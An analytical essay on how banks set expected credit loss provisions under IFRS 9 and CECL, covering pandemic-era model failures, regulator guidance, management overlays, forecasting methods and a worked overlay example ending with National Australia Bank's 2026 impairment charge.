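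Cherry and colleagues compared regions and found that forbearance tracked missing defaults better than the other relief programmes did. This evidence is less convincing than the comparison at the limit. Mortgage borrowers had to ask for forbearance, so regions in trouble would have had both more requests and more predicted defaults, regardless of what kept people from defaulting.

Even so, 6.85% is not a reliable estimate of the rate that would have occurred without support. The model relates late payments to unemployment in the same month, but hardly anyone who lost a job at the end of March could have been 30 days late in April. The model also had to extrapolate, because unemployment reached almost 15%, while the national peak in the years used to fit the model was about 10%. Forbearance may also have postponed some of the missing defaults rather than prevented them.

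The way borrowers left forbearance suggests that many of these defaults really had been prevented. By May 2021, about three-quarters of the mortgage borrowers had left. Across all types of debt, about a third of those who had left had never skipped a payment, and about a fifth more had caught up within two months. Only about 7% needed a change to their loan terms. But the people still in forbearance owed about $60bn in skipped payments and tended to be poorer and financially weaker, so a bank reviewing its allowance in the spring of 2021 had good reason to worry about them.

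### What the IASB and the ECB told banks

Banks had to close their books for the first quarter of 2020 a few weeks into the first lockdowns. On 27 March, the IASB's *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020) told them not to apply their existing methods mechanically, because relationships the methods relied on might no longer hold. Banks were to account for both the pandemic and state support, and had to consider overlays if their models couldn't reflect the pandemic. Like the ECB, the IASB held that a payment holiday for a whole class of borrowers should not automatically trigger a stage transfer. The IFRS Foundation's *Application of IFRS 9 in the light of the coronavirus uncertainty* (2020) stressed that the IASB document did not change IFRS 9.

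Five days later, in a more specific letter to the large euro-area banks, *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic*, Enria (2020) warned against "excessively procyclical assumptions" as chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board. A worse GDP outlook could multiply a bank's probabilities of default, and the way the bank extended a short-term forecast over the remaining life of its loans could affect provisions more than the slump itself.

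The letter advised banks to start from the ECB's March 2020 forecasts and adjust them for the lockdowns and public support, both of which the forecasts left out. Beyond the three calendar years the forecasts covered, banks should use long-term averages, and they could return to these sooner than usual. The ECB would not object if a bank assumed the economy would rebound within 2020.

The return to average that Enria described was a return to the average growth rate of GDP, which need not bring GDP back to its old path. Suppose GDP falls from 100 to 90 and then grows by its usual 1.5% a year. It reaches only 91.4 after one year and 92.7 after two. A loss model driven by GDP growth would forecast ordinary losses for both years, but one driven by unemployment would probably keep forecasting high defaults.

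Under the letter, banks were also expected to consider collective stage transfers for only part of a portfolio. A bank that judged a fifth of its hotel loans to have become significantly riskier could book lifetime losses on a fifth of them.

This was useful advice, but it favoured lower provisions. Enria told banks that the ECB would accept forecasts of a quick rebound, but gave no similar assurance to banks that expected a long slump. In Britain, a law firm's summary, *PRA letter on impairment of loans to borrowers affected by Covid-19* (2020), concluded that the regulator's letter was apparently meant to discourage excessive provisions. Pressure towards lower provisions is hard to reconcile with the unbiased estimate that IFRS 9 requires.

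By the autumn the ECB had the opposite worry, that banks were provisioning too little. Bloomberg's *ECB Warns European Banks May Need More Bad-Loan Provisions* (2020) reported the ECB's finding that provisions on loans to companies were lower than in earlier crises and in the US. The ECB attributed this partly to state support and partly to the banks' weak profits. The second reason is worrying, because a bank's profits should not influence its estimate of losses. Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, thought that provisions looked optimistic in some cases, and that guarantees and payment holidays might have delayed the losses. On 4 December the ECB gave banks further guidance in *Identification and measurement of credit risk in the context of the coronavirus* (2020).

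The delayed losses did not arrive in 2021 either. By July 2021, euro-area banks were projecting lower provisions, according to an ECB presentation (2021). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2021* (2021) described the risk of widespread corporate defaults and bank losses as much lower than six months earlier, and noted that several support schemes had ended without disruption. European banks had provisioned less than American banks and came closer to the actual losses, but they might have looked reckless if governments had withdrawn support early.

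### Overlays that lowered and raised the estimate

In spring 2020, a bank could well need a negative overlay, one that lowered its model's loss forecast. Suppose a bank has 1,000m of loans and an LGD of 40%. Record unemployment raises the model's PD from 3% to 7%, which gives an expected loss of 28m. The bank judges that state support will prevent half of the extra defaults, which reduces the PD to 5% and the expected loss to 20m. It therefore books an overlay of −8m.

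A year later unemployment has fallen and the model's PD is back at 3%, for a loss of 12m. But a tenth of the borrowers are still on payment holidays, and the bank fears that one in five of them will default when the holidays end. The PD is now 90% × 3% + 10% × 20%, or 4.7%, and the expected loss is 18.8m, so the bank adds an overlay of 6.8m. Both overlays are needed because the model can't account for state support. It overstates losses in 2020 by counting defaults that the support will prevent, and may understate them in 2021 by leaving out defaults that the support only postponed.

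Public data rarely show overlays separately, but the timing of US allowance releases fits this account. In the Federal Reserve data, unemployment fell from 13% to 7% between the second and fourth quarters of 2020, while the allowances of CECL banks fell by only about 4%. A model driven mainly by unemployment would probably have released much more. In *Implementing CECL During the Pandemic*, Pinello and Puschaver examined selected bank disclosures and concluded that managers often influenced the model's results and sometimes overrode them.

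### Whether the 2020 forecasts were wrong

The case against the banks is that they knew about government support and still raised their loss estimates. Accounting standards require a forecast of what will happen, including the effect of government policy, so a forecast that assumes no support does not comply. US banks provisioned $53bn in the first quarter of 2020 and $62bn in the second, although the CARES Act had been law for three months by the end of June.

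The banks knew that the support existed but not how long it would last. The extra $600 a week for the unemployed was due to end in late July, and the automatic pause on federal student loan payments in September. A ban on foreclosures was originally due to end in May, but the government extended it several times. A bank that assumed in June 2020 that support would end as scheduled could reasonably expect many unemployed borrowers to run out of money that autumn.

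The total allowance can't show whether a bank's model was wrong, because it averages over scenarios. Suppose a bank in June 2020 gave a 40% chance to a scenario in which the government renewed its support, with a PD of 2%, and a 60% chance to one in which support ended on schedule, with a PD of 6%. On 1,000m of loans with an LGD of 40%, the scenario losses are 8m and 24m, and the allowance is 17.6m. If the government renews its support and the bank loses 8m, the allowance was more than twice what the bank needed, but the model was right about losses with support. The only question is whether the bank should have given renewal more than a 40% chance. If support is renewed and the bank loses only 4m, it also overestimated losses with support.

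Separating the two readings would require the scenarios that banks recorded in mid-2020, with their weights and the dates on which banks assumed support would end. It would also help to rerun the banks' models with actual economic data. If the models then predicted defaults accurately, the error was in the economic forecast, and GDP did recover faster than many expected, growing by 7.5% in the third quarter after falling by 8.9% in the second. Cherry and colleagues in effect ran this test for mortgages. Their model used actual unemployment and house prices and still predicted far too many late payments. A better economic forecast would therefore not have been enough, because the relation between unemployment and default had changed.

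Loans that received less support are another source of evidence, because a model fitted to ordinary recessions should do better on them. Consistent with this, large mortgages just above the federal limit had fewer missing defaults than those just below it. But their borrowers received other kinds of help, and many lenders offered forbearance voluntarily, so these loans don't show what would have happened without support.

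US charge-offs in the last quarter of 2021, after the support ended, were half their level a year earlier. If support had only postponed defaults, losses should have jumped by then. The fall suggests that support prevented many defaults for good, and that banks were slow to recognize this.

On balance, the US provisions of spring 2020 look like a defensible forecast from models that were wrong about the effect of unemployment. They are weak evidence for or against the banks' skill, because the five thousand banks that made forecasts all faced the same pandemic and the same Congress. Their results therefore amount to little more than a single observation.

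### The shocks of 2022, 2025 and 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised energy prices, and central banks increased interest rates sharply to contain inflation. US banks stopped releasing allowances almost at once. According to the FDIC (2022), first-quarter provisions rose by $19.7bn from a year earlier, from −$14.5bn to about $5.2bn. The FDIC attributed the rise to loan growth and to economic and geopolitical uncertainty. But $5.2bn is less than half of what banks provisioned in an ordinary quarter of 2019, so the rise is better described as the end of the pandemic releases than as a forecast of a new crisis.

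European banks were more exposed to the energy shock, and their overlays were large. According to the ECB, overlays made up roughly a quarter of the coverage on performing loans at the end of 2023, almost two years after the invasion. This figure doesn't show how much was for energy or interest rates, or how much the banks later needed. Rate rises are especially slow to take effect because borrowers with a fixed rate don't pay more until it expires. In September 2025, the UK regulator still thought the full effect might not have appeared.

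The United States announced broad import tariffs in April 2025 and suspended many of them a week later. So a bank that provisioned for tariffs had to forecast trade policy as well as its effect on borrowers, just as banks in 2020 had to forecast how long pandemic support would last. If a bank's losses stay low, it may have overestimated the harm from tariffs, or the government may have imposed lower tariffs than the bank assumed.

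Low losses so far would be weak evidence, because charge-offs can lag a downturn. In the 2007–09 crisis, US output fell fastest in the last quarter of 2008, but charge-offs peaked a year later. With a similar delay, the main effect on charge-offs would come in 2026 or later for the tariffs, and in 2027 for the Middle East conflict of 2026. It is too early to compare a provision booked in 2026, such as National Australia Bank's, with the losses that follow.

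Banks can prepare for that comparison now by recording which borrowers each provision covers. A bank that provisions for its exporters, for example, can later compare their defaults with those of similar companies that sell only at home. It can't do this if it books one amount for "geopolitical uncertainty" across all its loans, because it can't tell which defaults the provision was supposed to cover.

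## Changing the model's inputs, parameters or estimation

A bank that changes its model has to decide which borrowers a shock affects and by how much. It can avoid that decision by booking a single amount for "geopolitical uncertainty" instead. An auditor can find a model change in an input or a formula, and the bank can rerun past years to see whether the change would have improved its forecasts. The change also applies to every similar loan, including new ones.

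The best argument for changing the model is that higher PDs also move loans between stages. In the earlier example, a bank has 1,000m of loans and an LGD of 40%, and a tariff raises the PD of its exporters, a tenth of the book, from 2% to 15%. If the bank counts one-year losses on every loan, the ECL rises from 8m to 13.2m, of which the exporters account for 6m. But exporters whose risk has risen this much belong in Stage 2, where the bank must count lifetime losses. If their loans have three years to run and the PD stays at 15% a year, about 39% of them will default, and their lifetime loss before discounting is 15.4m. The ECL is then 22.6m. A bank that left its PDs unchanged and added 5.2m to the total would cover little more than a third of the 14.6m increase.

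Many banks miss this effect. In the ECB's second survey, only 49% of banks reported that their overlays or in-model adjustments at least partly affected the staging of loans. Only 2% to 10% of banks, depending on the risk, relied on in-model adjustments alone, while 53% to 76% used overlays.

### Scenarios and weights

The quickest fix is to give the bad scenarios more weight. In the three-scenario example, losses of 6m, 12m and 24m with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gave an ECL of 9.6m. Changing the weights to 40%, 35% and 25% raises it to 12.6m. The bank needs no new model and can reverse the change next quarter. But no set of weights can raise the ECL above 24m, the loss in the worst scenario. The bank also can't tell from a single outcome whether 25% was a better weight for that scenario than 10%.

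The bank can instead add a scenario for the new risk. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy d-fine, lists this among the possible in-model adjustments, along with higher PDs for certain industries and collective stage transfers. But the bank still uses the old macro model to calculate the new scenario's loss. Suppose the bank adds a trade war in which GDP and unemployment stay at their baseline values. The model's loss for this scenario is then the baseline 6m. If the bank gives the trade war a weight of 20% and scales down the other three scenarios in proportion, adding this risk lowers the ECL allowance from 9.6m to 8.9m.

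The ECB found that 19% of banks handled geopolitical risk through the narrative behind their scenarios or by making existing scenarios harsher. These methods work only if the macro model contains a variable that the trade war affects. A few banks used such a variable, identifying exposed clients by their dependence on foreign demand.

### Capped, averaged and lagged inputs

When an economic forecast goes beyond anything in the model's data, the bank can cap it at the edge of the operating boundary. In the one-factor formula, capping the state of the economy at −3 when the forecast is −4 reduces the PD from 29% to 17%. A cap stops the model from extrapolating, but the model then can't distinguish between recessions of different severity beyond the boundary. In 2020 a cap would have lowered loss forecasts that turned out too high, although they were too high because of state support. The same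 cap would understate losses in an equally deep recession without support.

Bailey reports that some UK banks now require an operating boundary for every new model and test how the model responds to inputs outside it. Others had no such process and no plans for one.

Averaging an input over several quarters makes the allowance less volatile but slower to respond. Suppose unemployment is 4% for three quarters, jumps to 13%, and then falls to 9%, 7% and 6%. Its four-quarter average is only 6.25% in the quarter of the jump and peaks at 8.75% three quarters later, when unemployment is already down to 6%.

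Rostampour objects that averaging removes short-term noise but doesn't stop forecast errors from carrying over into later years' PDs. He proposes a Kalman filter, which repeatedly updates an estimate from noisy signals. His version also pulls the estimate towards a neutral long-run state of the economy. The filter made lifetime PDs smoother in his artificial portfolio, but smoother PDs are not necessarily more accurate. After a location shift, the filter would pull them towards a level that no longer applies.

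Lags are easier to justify, because borrowers who lose their income often take months to default. A lag mostly changes when losses arrive over the life of a loan. It can also change the allowance for Stage 1 loans, because a one-year lag pushes defaults from next year's recession beyond the 12-month horizon. Payment holidays lengthen the delay, so a lag estimated from earlier recessions will be too short.

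### Higher PDs for selected sectors

A bank can also override the PDs of the sectors it expects to suffer, as in the example of the exporters. This avoids the averaging problem without changing the macro model. The 15% is still a judgement, and the override relies on the bank's industry codes to identify the affected firms. A haulier that works only for exporters may be in as much trouble as they are, but the override would miss it because it is coded as transport.

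Overrides can also count the same harm twice. The bank might enter the tariff as a multiplier of 7.5, which raises a PD from 2% to 15%. A year later, an exporter files poor accounts because of the tariff, and the rating model raises the exporter's PD to 6%. If the multiplier is still in place, it raises this to 45%. The bank has to reduce the override as the damage reaches borrowers' own ratings, which requires knowing how much of the damage those ratings already reflect.

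### Interest rates and other new drivers

Adding a missing driver to the macro model is a more lasting fix. Interest rates are one such driver, and banks have long records of them. But central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong and defaults are low, so a regression on past data may find that higher rates go with fewer defaults.

A better approach is to calculate how the interest rate changes each borrower's payment as a share of income. A 25-year mortgage of £200,000 costs about £850 a month at 2% and £1,290 at 6%. For a household with an income of £3,500 a month, the payment rises from 24% to 37% of income. The bank already has many customers who pay 37%, and can estimate the effect from their defaults without waiting for several episodes of rising rates. However, those customers chose the larger payment, and a household pushed to 37% by a rate rise may cope less well.

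For commercial property, the ECB recommends a similar method, in which the bank recalculates borrowers' financial ratios at higher rates and derives new ratings from them.

Such changes are slow. UK banks are replacing weak models under multi-year plans, and Bailey expects gaps in the monitoring of models trained on recent data, because losses take time to appear. *Capturing emerging and novel risks in credit provisioning* (2025), by the accounting firm EY, recommends adding external or synthetic data to the sample as a shortcut, so that the model covers conditions the bank has never experienced. External data can be real evidence, but synthetic data only reproduce the relation that the bank assumed when it generated them, so a good fit to them does not show that the relation is true.

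### Finer segments and sector-level scenarios

When a bank divides its loans into finer segments, each segment soon has too few defaults to estimate from. The method behind the Canadian climate exercise avoids this by using sector-specific factors estimated from a much larger sample of companies. Alaghmandan and colleagues recommend such factors for tariffs as well.

The method starts with companies whose PDs are available both with and without the scenario. For each company, the analyst calculates how much the scenario changes the log-odds of default, ln(PD ÷ (1 − PD)). Within each industry, a regression then relates this change to the company's region and credit grade. The result is an add-on, δ, for every combination of industry, region, grade and year. The bank applies it to its own borrower's PD:

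scenario PD = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[ln(PD ÷ (1 − PD)) + δ]))

If a tariff raises the typical PD in a group from 2% to 5%, δ is about 0.95. A borrower in the same group with a PD of 1% then moves to about 2.5%. Adding δ to the log-odds keeps every PD between 0% and 100%, whereas a multiplier can push a PD above 100%. The estimate for a group with very few companies mostly reflects the rest of its industry.

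The regression is easier than obtaining the PDs it needs, one for each sample company under the scenario. In Canada, a data vendor supplied these for all 36,000 companies, using three models of climate policy and the economy. Any error in the vendor's PDs carries over into the bank's. To apply the method to a new tariff, someone would first have to estimate the tariff's effect on thousands of companies from their sales, margins and suppliers. Alaghmandan and colleagues also calculate lifetime losses for every loan regardless of stage, so a bank that used the method for its accounts would have to assign the stages itself.

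Some UK banks build the estimate from data on their own borrowers. Bailey describes models that combine a company's emissions with carbon prices and borrowing costs to estimate whether the company could still repay its loans. For mortgages, banks use a home's location to estimate flood damage and its energy rating to estimate the cost of improvements. Missing data limit how many loans these models cover. No bank had found an immediate material effect on its ECL, so there are no losses yet to check the models against.

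### The extreme observations of 2020

Banks' loss models depend on economic forecasts, and forecasters had to decide what to do with the data from spring 2020. In April alone, the US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points, roughly a hundred times its usual monthly change. Many forecasts come from a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several variables from their own and each other's recent values. The standard way to fit a VAR minimises squared errors, so an error a hundred times the usual size counts ten thousand times as much, and a few months can outweigh decades of data.

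Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the extreme months but allowed their shocks to be larger:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ is the variables in month t, C and the B's are the coefficients to estimate, and εₜ is a shock of ordinary size. The factor sₜ is 1 through February 2020. Lenza and Primiceri fitted the model to monthly US data on jobs, spending and prices, and estimated factors of about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing each month's data by its factor turns the equation back into an ordinary VAR, in which April 2020 has about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month.

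Lenza and Primiceri found that the estimated effects of an unemployment shock grew without limit when they treated the three months as ordinary data. Dropping the months gave much the same coefficients as their own method but different forecast ranges, because it implies that shocks returned to their normal size in June 2020. They instead assumed that the excess would fade by 20% a month, as they had no later data from which to estimate the rate. Shocks that were 20 times their normal size in May would still be about five times normal in December.

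Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, took an existing model of eleven US series, estimated its coefficients on data up to January 2020, and published its forecasts every month from April 2020. They started each forecast from the latest data but did not use those data to re-estimate the coefficients.

The first forecasts were too optimistic. In April the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. GDP fell by about 9%, and unemployment averaged 13.1%. In May, once the April data were available, the model was too pessimistic. It predicted that unemployment would stay above 13% until the end of 2021, but unemployment fell below 6%. From July onwards, the forecasts were about as good as the median of a survey of professional forecasters, although both missed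 the rise in inflation in 2021.

Protecting the coefficients from distortion could not help in May, because they described ordinary recessions, in which the effects of shocks last. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) estimated the pandemic as a separate shock and found that its effects were much larger but shorter, with unemployment back on its earlier path after about a year. Even a bank that cleaned its data perfectly could still have entered a forecast of a long slump into its loss model.

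Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using the data from July onwards. When they tried Lenza and Primiceri's method in their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the ranges were unreasonably wide in hindsight because the estimated factor faded slowly. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it "may" do so. *Pandemic Priors* finds that the best estimate discounts most of the information from those months but not all of it.

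How a model handles changing volatility matters much less for the central forecast than for the range around it. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compared 19 models on data from the end of 2020 onwards. The choice of volatility method changed the accuracy of the central forecasts by less than 1%, but the methods differed in how well they predicted the whole range of outcomes.

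For a bank, the range affects the allowance itself, because PDs rise faster as the economy gets worse. In the one-factor formula, a central forecast of −1 for the state of the economy gives a PD of 3.5% if the bank is certain of it. The average PD is 4.8% if the bank considers 0 and −2 equally likely, and 8.5% if it considers +1 and −3 equally likely, which more than doubles the ECL without changing the central forecast.

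### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

Forecasters often respond to a surprise by adding their latest error to the next forecast, which economists call intercept correction:

corrected forecast = model's forecast + (latest outcome − model's forecast of that outcome)

*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows that the corrected forecast is unbiased if the constant in the true equation has changed once, before the forecast date, and the model is otherwise right. If nothing has changed, the correction only makes the forecast noisier. In the table, a model always predicts a default rate of 2%, and the actual rate in the first year is 3.8%.

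| | First-year error | Corrected forecast for second year | Second-year outcome | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise | +1.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | +1.8 | 0 |
| Passing rise | +1.8 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0 | −1.8 |

Real default rates also vary at random. If this variation has variance σ² and is independent from year to year, the uncorrected forecast has an error variance of σ² when nothing has changed. The corrected forecast adds last year's random error to this year's, so its error variance is 2σ². After a lasting shift of size d, the average squared error is d² + σ² without the correction and still 2σ² with it. The correction therefore reduces the average squared error only if the shift is larger than σ, the typical size of the random error. Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise, but the forecast takes longer to adjust to a real shift.

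At the end of the first year, the bank doesn't know which row of the table applies. If it puts the chance of a lasting rise at 60%, the expected default rate is 2% + 60% × 1.8 points, or about 3.1%. This partial correction will be wrong in either case, but it meets IFRS 9's requirement for an unbiased estimate better than correcting fully or not at all.

Payment holidays make the method dangerous. In the earlier example, a model predicted a default rate of 5% at 12% unemployment, but payment holidays kept the recorded rate at 1.5%, an error of −3.5 percentage points. If unemployment then falls to 8%, the model predicts 3%, and adding that error gives an impossible forecast of −0.5%. Correcting the log-odds instead gives 0.9%, which is possible but far too low if the postponed defaults are about to occur.

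### Fitting a new risk to too little data

The ECB prefers overlays for novel risks because it believes that fitting a model to too little data on them "sacrifices model quality". Its report does not compare forecasts to support this claim, but a simple calculation can test it.

Return to the model that left out inflation, where each extra point of inflation truly adds 0.3 points to the default rate. Suppose the bank now estimates this effect from 28 quarters of data. The typical error in its estimate is about

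σ ÷ (√n × v)

where σ is the random variation in the default rate (0.5 points here), n is the number of quarters and v is the standard deviation of inflation in the data. The bank then uses the estimate at 8% inflation, six points above the old average, which multiplies the error by six. The alternative is to judge the effect from borrowers' accounts. The table assumes that such a judgement is typically off by 0.15 and shows the resulting errors in the default rate, in percentage points.

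| Method | Inflation varied by 0.5 points | Inflation varied by 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leave inflation out | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Estimate the effect from the data | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Judge the effect | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average of estimate and judgement | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The ECB is right in the second column, where inflation hardly moved and the fitted model is worse than one that ignores inflation. In the first column, the fitted model is much better than one that ignores inflation, and it is less accurate than judgement only because the judgement is fairly good. If the judgement were typically off by 0.25, its error would be 1.5 points and the fitted model would be more accurate. In practice, the estimate would probably be less accurate than the formula implies, because inflation tends to move together with interest rates and other drivers, which makes their effects hard to separate in a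 regression.

Folpmers (2024), a partner at Deloitte, objects that inflation isn't novel. Banks have 25 years of quarterly euro-area figures, covering both high and low inflation, and can relate them to default rates. He also objects that the ECB gives no criteria for deciding when the data suffice. The second objection is stronger than the first, because those 25 years include only one surge to around 10%, when governments were also subsidising energy bills. For trade wars or energy shortages, most banks have even less data.

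The ECB's claim also applies only to fitting a risk statistically, and the ECB accepts in-model adjustments made by hand. A bank can keep its well-estimated coefficients and use judgement to add an effect of 0.3 for inflation. Its forecast of the default rate is then exactly as good as one from an overlay based on the same judgement, and the higher PDs also affect which stage each loan is assigned to.

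## How an overlay is built

An overlay can match a good model change if the bank works out just as carefully how a new risk affects its borrowers. McCaul and Walter want banks to quantify the risk sector by sector and then identify the clients it affects. They criticise "umbrella overlays", single amounts that cover unrelated risks or very different borrowers.

To build a more specific overlay, a bank names the risk, finds the exposed borrowers, and estimates how the risk affects their cash flow and collateral. It uses these estimates to calculate new PDs and LGDs. It then subtracts whatever its model already includes, moves the worst-affected loans to Stage 2, and records its assumptions.

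To illustrate the steps, suppose a bank has just lent 1,000m to businesses for three years. Every borrower has a PD of 2% a year and an LGD of 40%, and owes the full amount until the end of the term. All the loans are in Stage 1, so the ECL before discounting is 8m. Then a conflict raises the price of diesel by 30%.

### Naming the risk and finding the borrowers

The bank defines the risk as a 30% rise in diesel prices for the next year, rather than as "geopolitical uncertainty", because it can look up how much each borrower spends on fuel. It finds that it has lent 100m to 200 hauliers, in loans of 0.5m each, and 100m to farms. The other 800m went to firms that use little fuel. But a haulier's industry code doesn't show whether its contracts let it pass higher fuel prices on to customers, and the bank has no database of contracts. It reads the contracts of 40 hauliers picked at random and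 finds that 20 of them work at fixed prices. It therefore assumes that half of the haulier loans, or 50m, are to firms with fixed prices.

McCaul and Walter consider this kind of sampling good practice. It takes much less work than reading 200 sets of contracts, but a sample of 40 is consistent with a true share between about 36% and 64%.

### Stressing the borrowers' accounts

Next, the bank recalculates the accounts of a typical borrower in each group. Besides the higher diesel price, it assumes that a weaker economy will cut every borrower's sales by 2%. The table shows the result for every 100 of sales. Cover is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due.

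| | Haulier, fixed prices | Haulier, fuel surcharge | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Other operating costs | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Cash for debt payments | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Debt payments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cover before the shock | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Extra fuel cost | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Recovered from customers | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lost sales | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cash for debt payments after the shock | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11 |
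| Cover after the shock | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.1 |

Suppose the bank's rating model gives a PD of 2% to firms with cover of at least 1.5, 4% to firms with cover between 1 and 1.5, and 12% to firms below 1. The hauliers with fixed prices then move to 12%, and the other hauliers and the farms to 4%.

The 12% is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from a rating model fitted to firms that got into trouble one at a time, for various reasons. A haulier with fixed prices now has a cash shortfall of 4.5 a year for every 100 of sales. If it holds 5 in cash it can get through the year, but if it holds 1 it will run out in less than three months. A careful bank would check its borrowers' cash balances and contract renewal dates.

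The shock also affects collateral. If many hauliers fail at once, the bank will have to sell their lorries in a weak market, so it raises the LGD on all haulier loans from 40% to 50%. It leaves the LGD on farm loans at 40%, because higher diesel prices should have less effect on land prices.

Banks adapt the same approach to other risks. McCaul and Walter describe banks that re-rate all their clients assuming higher carbon levies, and overlays that use households' payment history to simulate the strain of a higher cost of living.

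The bank in the example is certain that diesel will stay expensive for a year. If it gave this only a 50% chance, it would have to average the 12% with the PD at normal fuel prices. Otherwise the overlay would be a worst case, which IFRS 9 doesn't allow.

### Subtracting what the model already counts

The bank has entered the weaker GDP forecast into its macro model, which raises every PD from 2% to 2.5% and the ECL from 8m to 10m. The overlay should cover only the loss beyond this 10m.

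| Group | Loans | Model's one-year loss | Loss after stress | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauliers, fixed prices | 50m | 0.5m | 3.0m | 2.5m |
| Hauliers, fuel surcharge | 50m | 0.5m | 1.0m | 0.5m |
| Farms | 100m | 1.0m | 1.6m | 0.6m |
| Other firms | 800m | 8.0m | 8.0m | 0 |
| Total | 1,000m | 10.0m | 13.6m | 3.6m |

Double counting usually arises because different teams do the two calculations. The team that stressed the accounts may take its 5.6m for hauliers and farms, subtract the model's pre-shock figure of 1.6m, and propose an overlay of 4.0m. Another team then adds this to the model's latest figure of 10m, which already includes 0.4m of the same losses because of the weaker economy. The resulting ECL of 14.0m counts that 0.4m twice.

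The mistake grows as the macro model raises PDs further. If the model had raised every PD to 3.5% and the stressed PDs were the same, the correct overlay would be 2.8m, but the first team would still propose 4.0m.

Subtracting can also be wrong. If the stressed accounts had included only higher fuel costs and not lost sales, the model's increase would reflect a separate harm, and the bank should add the two estimates. The bank therefore has to know what each estimate includes. This is hardest when it has also given its bad scenarios more weight because of the same conflict, since it may not know how many fuel-related failures those scenarios already include.

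### Stage 2, and overlays on the total

The 3.6m overlay covers only one year of losses. Suppose the bank moves a loan to Stage 2 once the PD over its remaining life has at least doubled. That PD was 5.9% when the bank made the loans. If all PDs return to 2.5% after the first year, the PD over the remaining life is now 16.3% for the hauliers with fixed prices and 8.7% for the other hauliers and the farms. Only the first group moves to Stage 2, where its expected loss rises from 3.0m to 4.1m. This raises the ECL to 14.7m and the overlay to 4.7m.

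The bank read only 40 sets of contracts, so it can't identify most of the hauliers with fixed prices. But it can move half of the haulier loans to another stage collectively. The ECB regards this "top-down approach" as the equivalent of an overlay for stage transfers.

An overlay on PDs replaces the models' PDs, and the bank then calculates both the stages and the ECL from the new ones, as *Capturing emerging and novel risks in credit provisioning* recommends. The ECB still counts this as an overlay because the bank makes the change after the models have run. If the bank instead added 3.6m to its total, it would book 13.6m but leave every loan in Stage 1.

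The two kinds of overlay also respond differently when the loans change. If the hauliers with fixed prices repay half of their loans next month, an overlay on PDs falls automatically by about 1.8m, while an overlay on the total stays at 3.6m until somebody changes it.

McCaul and Walter add that overlays on the total tend to understate losses because they merge several dimensions of risk into one number. In the example, raising only the PD of the hauliers with fixed prices would add 1.9m to their one-year loss, and raising only their LGD would add 0.1m. Raising both would add 2.5m, because the higher LGD would then apply to many more defaults. A bank that estimated the effects separately and added them would miss a fifth of the increase. It could avoid this error by calculating the effects together, even if it then booked the result on the total.

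Some banks book lifetime losses on a whole vulnerable sector but leave the loans in Stage 1 and don't estimate how the shock changes the losses. The ECB criticises this shortcut. For the hauliers in the example, it gives lifetime losses of 2.9m at the model's PD of 2.5% and LGD of 40%, compared with 5.1m from the full calculation.

### Recording the assumptions

The finished overlay of 4.7m depends on about six assumptions, and some matter far more than others. If the share of hauliers with fixed prices were 36% or 64% rather than 50%, the overlay would be roughly 3.8m or 5.5m. If their PD were 8% rather than 12%, it would be 3.7m. At a PD of 6%, the overlay would drop to 2.1m, because the loans would no longer qualify for Stage 2.

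The bank should record each of these numbers with its source, and which model run it subtracted. Without the date and the 2.5%, nobody can check next quarter whether the overlay still fits the model. *Capturing emerging and novel risks in credit provisioning* also recommends naming the model's limitation, having someone independent review the overlay, and showing the ECL with and without the overlay.

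Good records also let the bank check each assumption separately. Within a few months it will know whether diesel stayed 30% more expensive and whether the surcharges worked as expected, long before it knows how many hauliers default.

### National Australia Bank's charge in 2026

National Australia Bank (NAB), the country's biggest business lender, faced a similar problem after conflict broke out in the Middle East. On 20 April 2026, NAB (2026) told the stock exchange to expect a credit impairment charge of A$706m for the six months to March. This charge is the amount deducted from profit for provisions.

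| Component | A$m |
|---|---|
| Losses assessed on individual customers | 541 |
| Release of ordinary collective provisions | −135 |
| *Underlying charge* | *406* |
| New economic forecast and scenario weights | 152 |
| New and larger sector adjustments | 201 |
| Sector adjustments released | −53 |
| *Forward-looking charge* | *300* |
| Total | 706 |

In the previous half-year the total was A$485m. The underlying charge fell from A$574m to A$406m, so the increase came entirely from forward-looking provisions, which went from a release of A$89m to a charge of A$300m.

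About half of the A$300m, A$152m, is not an overlay as the ECB defines it. It comes from a new baseline forecast and from raising the weight of the Australian downside scenario by 2.5 percentage points, to 45%. Most of it must be due to the weight. According to NAB's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), total provisions would be A$4,050m with a 100% weight on the baseline and A$9,258m with a 100% weight on the downside. Moving 2.5 points from the baseline to the downside therefore adds about A$130m, which leaves only about A$20m for the new forecast. The A$130m is a slight overestimate, because the totals include New Zealand.

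A 45% weight is surprisingly high for this downside scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10.3% in 2028 and house prices fall by 26.6% in the first year and 14.6% in the second. If the weights are read as probabilities, such a slump is almost as likely as the baseline, in which unemployment never exceeds 4.6%. The 45% is easier to defend if the downside represents every kind of bad outcome, including many milder ones. But the provisions then depend on a scenario more severe than most of the outcomes it represents.

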